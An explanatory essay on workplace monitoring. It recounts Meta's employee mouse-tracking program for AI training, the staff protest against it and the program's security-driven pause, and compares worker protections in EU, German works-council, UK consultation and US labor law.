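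Meta told the Irish data protection authority, its lead regulator under the GDPR, that EU employees' data was not part of the tool's "primary purpose". This is a weak defence because the GDPR also covers personal data that a company captures incidentally. Kleanthi Sardeli of NOYB, a privacy campaign group, objected that employees had written the chats for work and that training AI on them was incompatible with that purpose. Meta also told staff that it could not find or delete one person's data because it had separated the recordings from identifying details. If so, an employee who lost their job in May could not have had their recordings removed.

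Meta staff feared that the program would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some complained that it used up a month's home internet allowance within days, and others did not want to help build their own replacements. One employee analysed the program's log files with an AI tool and reported in a post that they included copied text, the addresses of websites visited, and the times when computers went to sleep and woke up. For someone working at home, those times could reveal a good deal about their evenings. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss the details. The post later disappeared, and Meta wouldn't say whether it had removed it.

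On 12 May, Meta employees left flyers in meeting rooms and on vending machines and toilet paper dispensers, asking colleagues to sign a petition against the company's mouse-tracking program (Paul, 2026, *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*). Some of Meta's staff in Britain began a drive to join a union. On 2 June, the company announced that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026).

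Three weeks later Meta halted the program entirely, but the reason was a security failure. Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that private conversations, performance data and transcripts had been accessible to everyone at the company. Any manager could therefore have seen some of the material that Meta had promised not to use for performance assessments. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the program was still suspended in September, not cancelled, and Meta would make it optional if it returned. The company hasn't said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

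More than 1,800 employees eventually signed the petition, a little over 2% of the workforce before the job cuts, though the share among US staff must have been higher. These workers had unusual advantages. They could read log files, write to thousands of colleagues on internal forums and get reporters interested. In about six weeks they won a pause button. A cleaner or a warehouse worker would have found even that concession much harder to win. The protest probably also made it more awkward for Meta to bring the program back unchanged after the security failure, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the failure itself.

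### What workers can gain from records

Monitoring can also favour workers. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice ruled that EU countries must make employers set up an "objective, reliable and accessible" system for measuring daily working time. A Spanish union had brought the case against Deutsche Bank because the bank did not record all the hours its staff worked. The Court reasoned that without records, workers, who are the weaker party, would struggle to prove that they had worked too long. An employer can meet this duty by recording when people start and stop work, without capturing screenshots or keystrokes.

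Records can also be fairer than a manager's memory. A manager may remember one late arrival by an employee he dislikes and forget five by a friend. But a record helps workers only if it measures something relevant and they can see all of it. Pharmacist Lannie Duong's clinic kept accurate appointment times, but they left out why her patients needed longer.

The UK government's consultation paper on monitoring, *Make Work Pay* (2026), lists similar benefits, including more consistent performance tracking, stronger security and the discovery of unsafe practices. A nurse who visits patients alone may welcome an alarm that transmits her location. She probably benefits less from a record of where she went after work, and her employer can provide the alarm without keeping that record.

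Employers may also let more people work from home if they can monitor them. That could be a good deal for someone with a long commute or a disabled child, who might lose the arrangement if a rule made monitoring impossible. It is uncertain how many employers would call people back to the office. An employer could test whether staff like the deal by letting them choose between the office and monitored work at home, although someone who can't travel to the office has little choice.

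### The German works council's say

Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer must reach agreement with the works council, which represents the workers, before introducing or using technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Since the 1970s the Federal Labour Court has taken "designed" to cover any device capable of monitoring them, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 it applied the rule to attendance records kept in an ordinary spreadsheet.

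If the employer and the works council can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. An employer that goes ahead without an agreement or a committee decision risks a court order to stop. The council can therefore bargain over details that a general law would hardly cover, such as who sees the data and when the employer must delete it. It can also demand that nobody use the data for discipline.

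A company that handled insurance claims wanted statistics on its claims handlers' workload, and a conciliation committee approved a system that would continuously record and evaluate individual steps of their work. The works council challenged the decision, and in April 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court struck it down. The court held that recording most of what employees did throughout their working hours seriously intruded on their personal rights, and that the employer's interest in the statistics didn't justify this. The works council could not block the system without the court, but an individual claims handler would have been much less likely to bring the case.

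Works councils sometimes want more recording. The council at a German residential care home tried to force the employer to introduce electronic time recording. In September 2022, the Federal Labour Court held that the council couldn't do so under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, because German law already required employers to record working hours. The decision surprised many employers, who had not known about the duty.

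Negotiating over monitoring is slow and sometimes cumbersome, since a routine software update can require another round of talks. Employees have the right to negotiate only where they have elected a works council. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have one, although these are mostly larger and employ around two in five private-sector workers. An agreement also doesn't make all monitoring legal, and Italy's regulator fined ARSAC despite the unions' approval.

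### Britain's consultation

The UK government consulted from 8 July to 30 September 2026 on digital tools that collect or analyse data about workers, with or without AI. The consultation covers England, Wales and Scotland. According to a survey of managers that the government cites, a third of organisations monitored employees' digital activity in 2025. Other estimates of the share of employers that use monitoring range from 20% to 85%, so the true figure is uncertain.

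As Margolis and Drury (2026) summarise, the government put forward three options:

- a statutory code of practice with supporting guidance
- a legal duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing monitoring
- guidance without legal force

The government did not say which option it preferred, according to Out-Law's *‘Consult first’ duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech*. The government's earlier policy plan had promised negotiation "with a view to agreement", and only the duty to consult would make that promise law.

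Under that duty, workers could complain to an employment tribunal (Global Workplace Insider, 2026). Employers who failed to consult could face protective awards, which are payments to affected workers that tribunals already order when employers skip consultation on redundancies (BDBF, *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies*, 2026).

A duty to negotiate would still be much weaker than the German right. In Germany, an employer that wanted to install software that takes screenshots of home workers' computers would need the works council's agreement or a committee decision. In Britain, it could hold serious talks, fail to agree and install the software anyway. The talks could still help, because the employer would have to explain its plans and might accept fewer screenshots to avoid a quarrel. The size of the payments would matter a lot, since a large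 company could treat a small award as a cost of installing the software.

### American law on watching organisers

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector workers who act together over pay or working conditions. Meta's employees cited the law on their flyers. It gave them a right to protest but no right to be consulted about the program.

The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law, held in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997) that an employer must generally bargain with its workers' union before installing hidden cameras. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and the remedy for a violation can be weak. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch installed hidden cameras without bargaining and disciplined workers it caught breaking its rules, the Board found that the company had acted illegally but let the discipline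 stand.

The Act also forbids employers to interfere with organising, and some surveillance counts as interference. Frerick and colleagues list practices the Board has found unlawful, such as managers watching workers through binoculars or posting guards where there had been none. Even giving workers the impression that the employer is spying on their organising can be illegal. But an employer may generally keep using cameras or software it installed before the organising began, as long as it doesn't redirect them to watch the organisers. Frerick and colleagues argue that this rewards employers for monitoring early and extensively.

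Monitoring can also make it hard for workers to prove that they were dismissed for union activity. Suppose a call centre dismisses an organiser for 40 minutes of idle time. To win, she must show that the employer knew about her organising and dismissed her partly because of it. The employer can then answer that it would have dismissed anyone with 40 idle minutes. Her best reply would be to show that colleagues with more idle time kept their jobs, but the employer holds that data. EU law now bans labour platforms from predicting union activity at all, which avoids such arguments about motive.

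Workers can't bring these cases to court themselves. They file a charge with the Board's general counsel, who decides whether to prosecute, so the general counsel's priorities matter a lot. In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, who then held the post, announced in a memo that she would ask the Board to adopt a new test for electronic monitoring:

1. The Board would look at all of an employer's monitoring and management practices together. If they would tend to keep a reasonable employee from organising or other protected activity, it would presume that they were illegal.
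2. The employer could answer that the practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need that it couldn't meet in a less harmful way. The Board would then weigh that need against the workers' rights.
3. If the employer's need prevailed, it would still have to tell workers which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information, unless special circumstances justified secrecy.

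This would have moved American law some way towards the *Bărbulescu* tests, and made it harder for employers to defend cameras by pointing out that they were already in place. Employers could reasonably object that "tend to" is vague, and that a company with ordinary security cameras and time clocks might have to defend all of them at once.

The test never became law, because only the Board or Congress could have adopted it. In February 2025 William Cowen, the acting general counsel under the Trump administration, withdrew the memo along with many others, citing a backlog of cases that his staff could not keep up with. The older case law still applies, so spying on organisers remains illegal. In July 2026 Frerick and colleagues asked the Board to adopt a similar presumption and to make disclosure a condition of lawful surveillance.
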